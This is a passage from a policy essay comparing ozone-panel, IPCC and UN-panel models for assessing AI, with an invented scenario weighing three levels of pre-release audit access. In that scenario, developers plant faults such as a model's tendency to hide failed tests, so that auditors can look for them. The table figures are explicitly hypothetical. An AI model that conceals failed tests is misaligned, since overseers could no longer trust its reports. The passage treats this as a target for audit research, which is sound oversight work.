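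Voluntary access also lets the company decide what the public learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would give lawmakers the evidence, but it might lead companies to refuse the next voluntary study. A general legal duty to give access would be fairer, because a company could not avoid scrutiny by cooperating less than its rivals.

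### An invented request

The following example is invented, including the dates and results. Suppose that in January 2027 a group of governments agrees to set a standard for auditing advanced AI models before release. They will choose it at a meeting in November, and they ask for a comparison of three levels of access:

1. Auditors use the finished model as a customer would.
2. They also get a version without its safeguards and can read the reasoning that the model produces before it answers.
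3. They also see the developer's internal test results and training records, and can interview its staff.

The governments want to know which faults each level would reveal, how long it would delay a release, and how much work it would take, but they do not ask which level is best.

An ozone-style group might have 15 members from developers, audit firms, business customers and government testing institutes. They could ask developers to plant 20 known faults in test copies of their models, such as a tendency to hide failed tests. Separate teams of auditors would then look for the faults at each level of access. The report might contain a table like this:

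| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 20 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| Delay to release | 1 week | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Auditors' work | 3 person-weeks | 10 person-weeks | 28 person-weeks |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 would reveal five more faults for two extra weeks of delay. Moving to level 3 would reveal four more for another five weeks. A government that worries mainly about slowing its industry might choose level 2, and one that worries about a rare disaster might choose level 3. Both would learn that even the deepest audit missed a quarter of the faults. The 28 person-weeks are about what METR spent at Anthropic, so at least that figure is realistic.

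The members would have reasons to challenge one another. Developers might exaggerate the delay, and audit firms might exaggerate what they could find with more access. A government tester who had worked with several developers could question both. The test is limited because faults that engineers plant may be easier or harder to find than those that arise during training.

If the IPCC and the UN AI panel's present methods were applied to the same request, governments would get quite different reports:

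| | What governments would get | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-style report | Estimates of what each level finds and costs | September 2027 | Depends on developers volunteering models and staff, and outsiders could not check all the evidence |
| IPCC-style report | A reviewed survey of published research, with a summary that governments had approved | Late 2029 | Misses the decision, and leaves out evidence that reviewers cannot obtain |
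| UN AI panel report | A brief that compares the three levels in words, using existing studies | Spring 2027 | No new tests, no duty to answer, and no published method for choosing evidence |

The dates are based on how long earlier reports took: six to nine months for the ozone technology panel, nearly three years for the IPCC's 1.5°C report, and about a month and a half for the UN AI panel.

The UN panel's brief could help governments phrase their request before the technical group started work. The IPCC-style summary would come too late for the first standard, but governments could use it when revising the standard, because they would already have agreed on the summary's wording. Only the ozone-style report would give governments numbers before November 2027, and only if enough developers took part.

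### What needs regulation first

Governments could adopt several of these features without regulating anyone. They could put precise questions to the UN AI panel, set a delivery date two months before a meeting, ask for a comparison of options, and continue to leave the text to the experts. Small technical groups would need some money and a way to recruit outsiders, but no new law.

An AI assessment body could only partly copy the ozone technology panel's use of industry experts. Some AI developers would probably help to assess monitoring or audits, where they have shared problems and less to lose. But they would have little reason to reveal how quickly they could meet a much stricter safety standard, because doing so might lead governments to adopt it. CFC users had the same worry in 1979.

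The ozone cycle of better substitutes and tighter limits needed a first limit to start. Governments set one in 1987 without good information about substitutes, but they also required regular reviews.

Governments could do something similar for AI with a modest audit rule. They might require developers of the most capable models to give auditors level 2 access, and promise to review the requirement every two years in light of a technical report. Developers would then need to know how to comply cheaply, and each would want the review to reflect its experience. Like participants in the ozone panel, rival developers would also need assurance that comparing their methods would not break antitrust law.

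The first rule could easily be too strict, which would delay useful products for little benefit, or too lax, which could give people false confidence in audited models. A scheduled review would limit the damage only if governments could change the rule without negotiating a new agreement. The Montreal Protocol gave its parties that power over CFCs, but neither the White House accord nor the proposed Manchester Compact has an equivalent yet.
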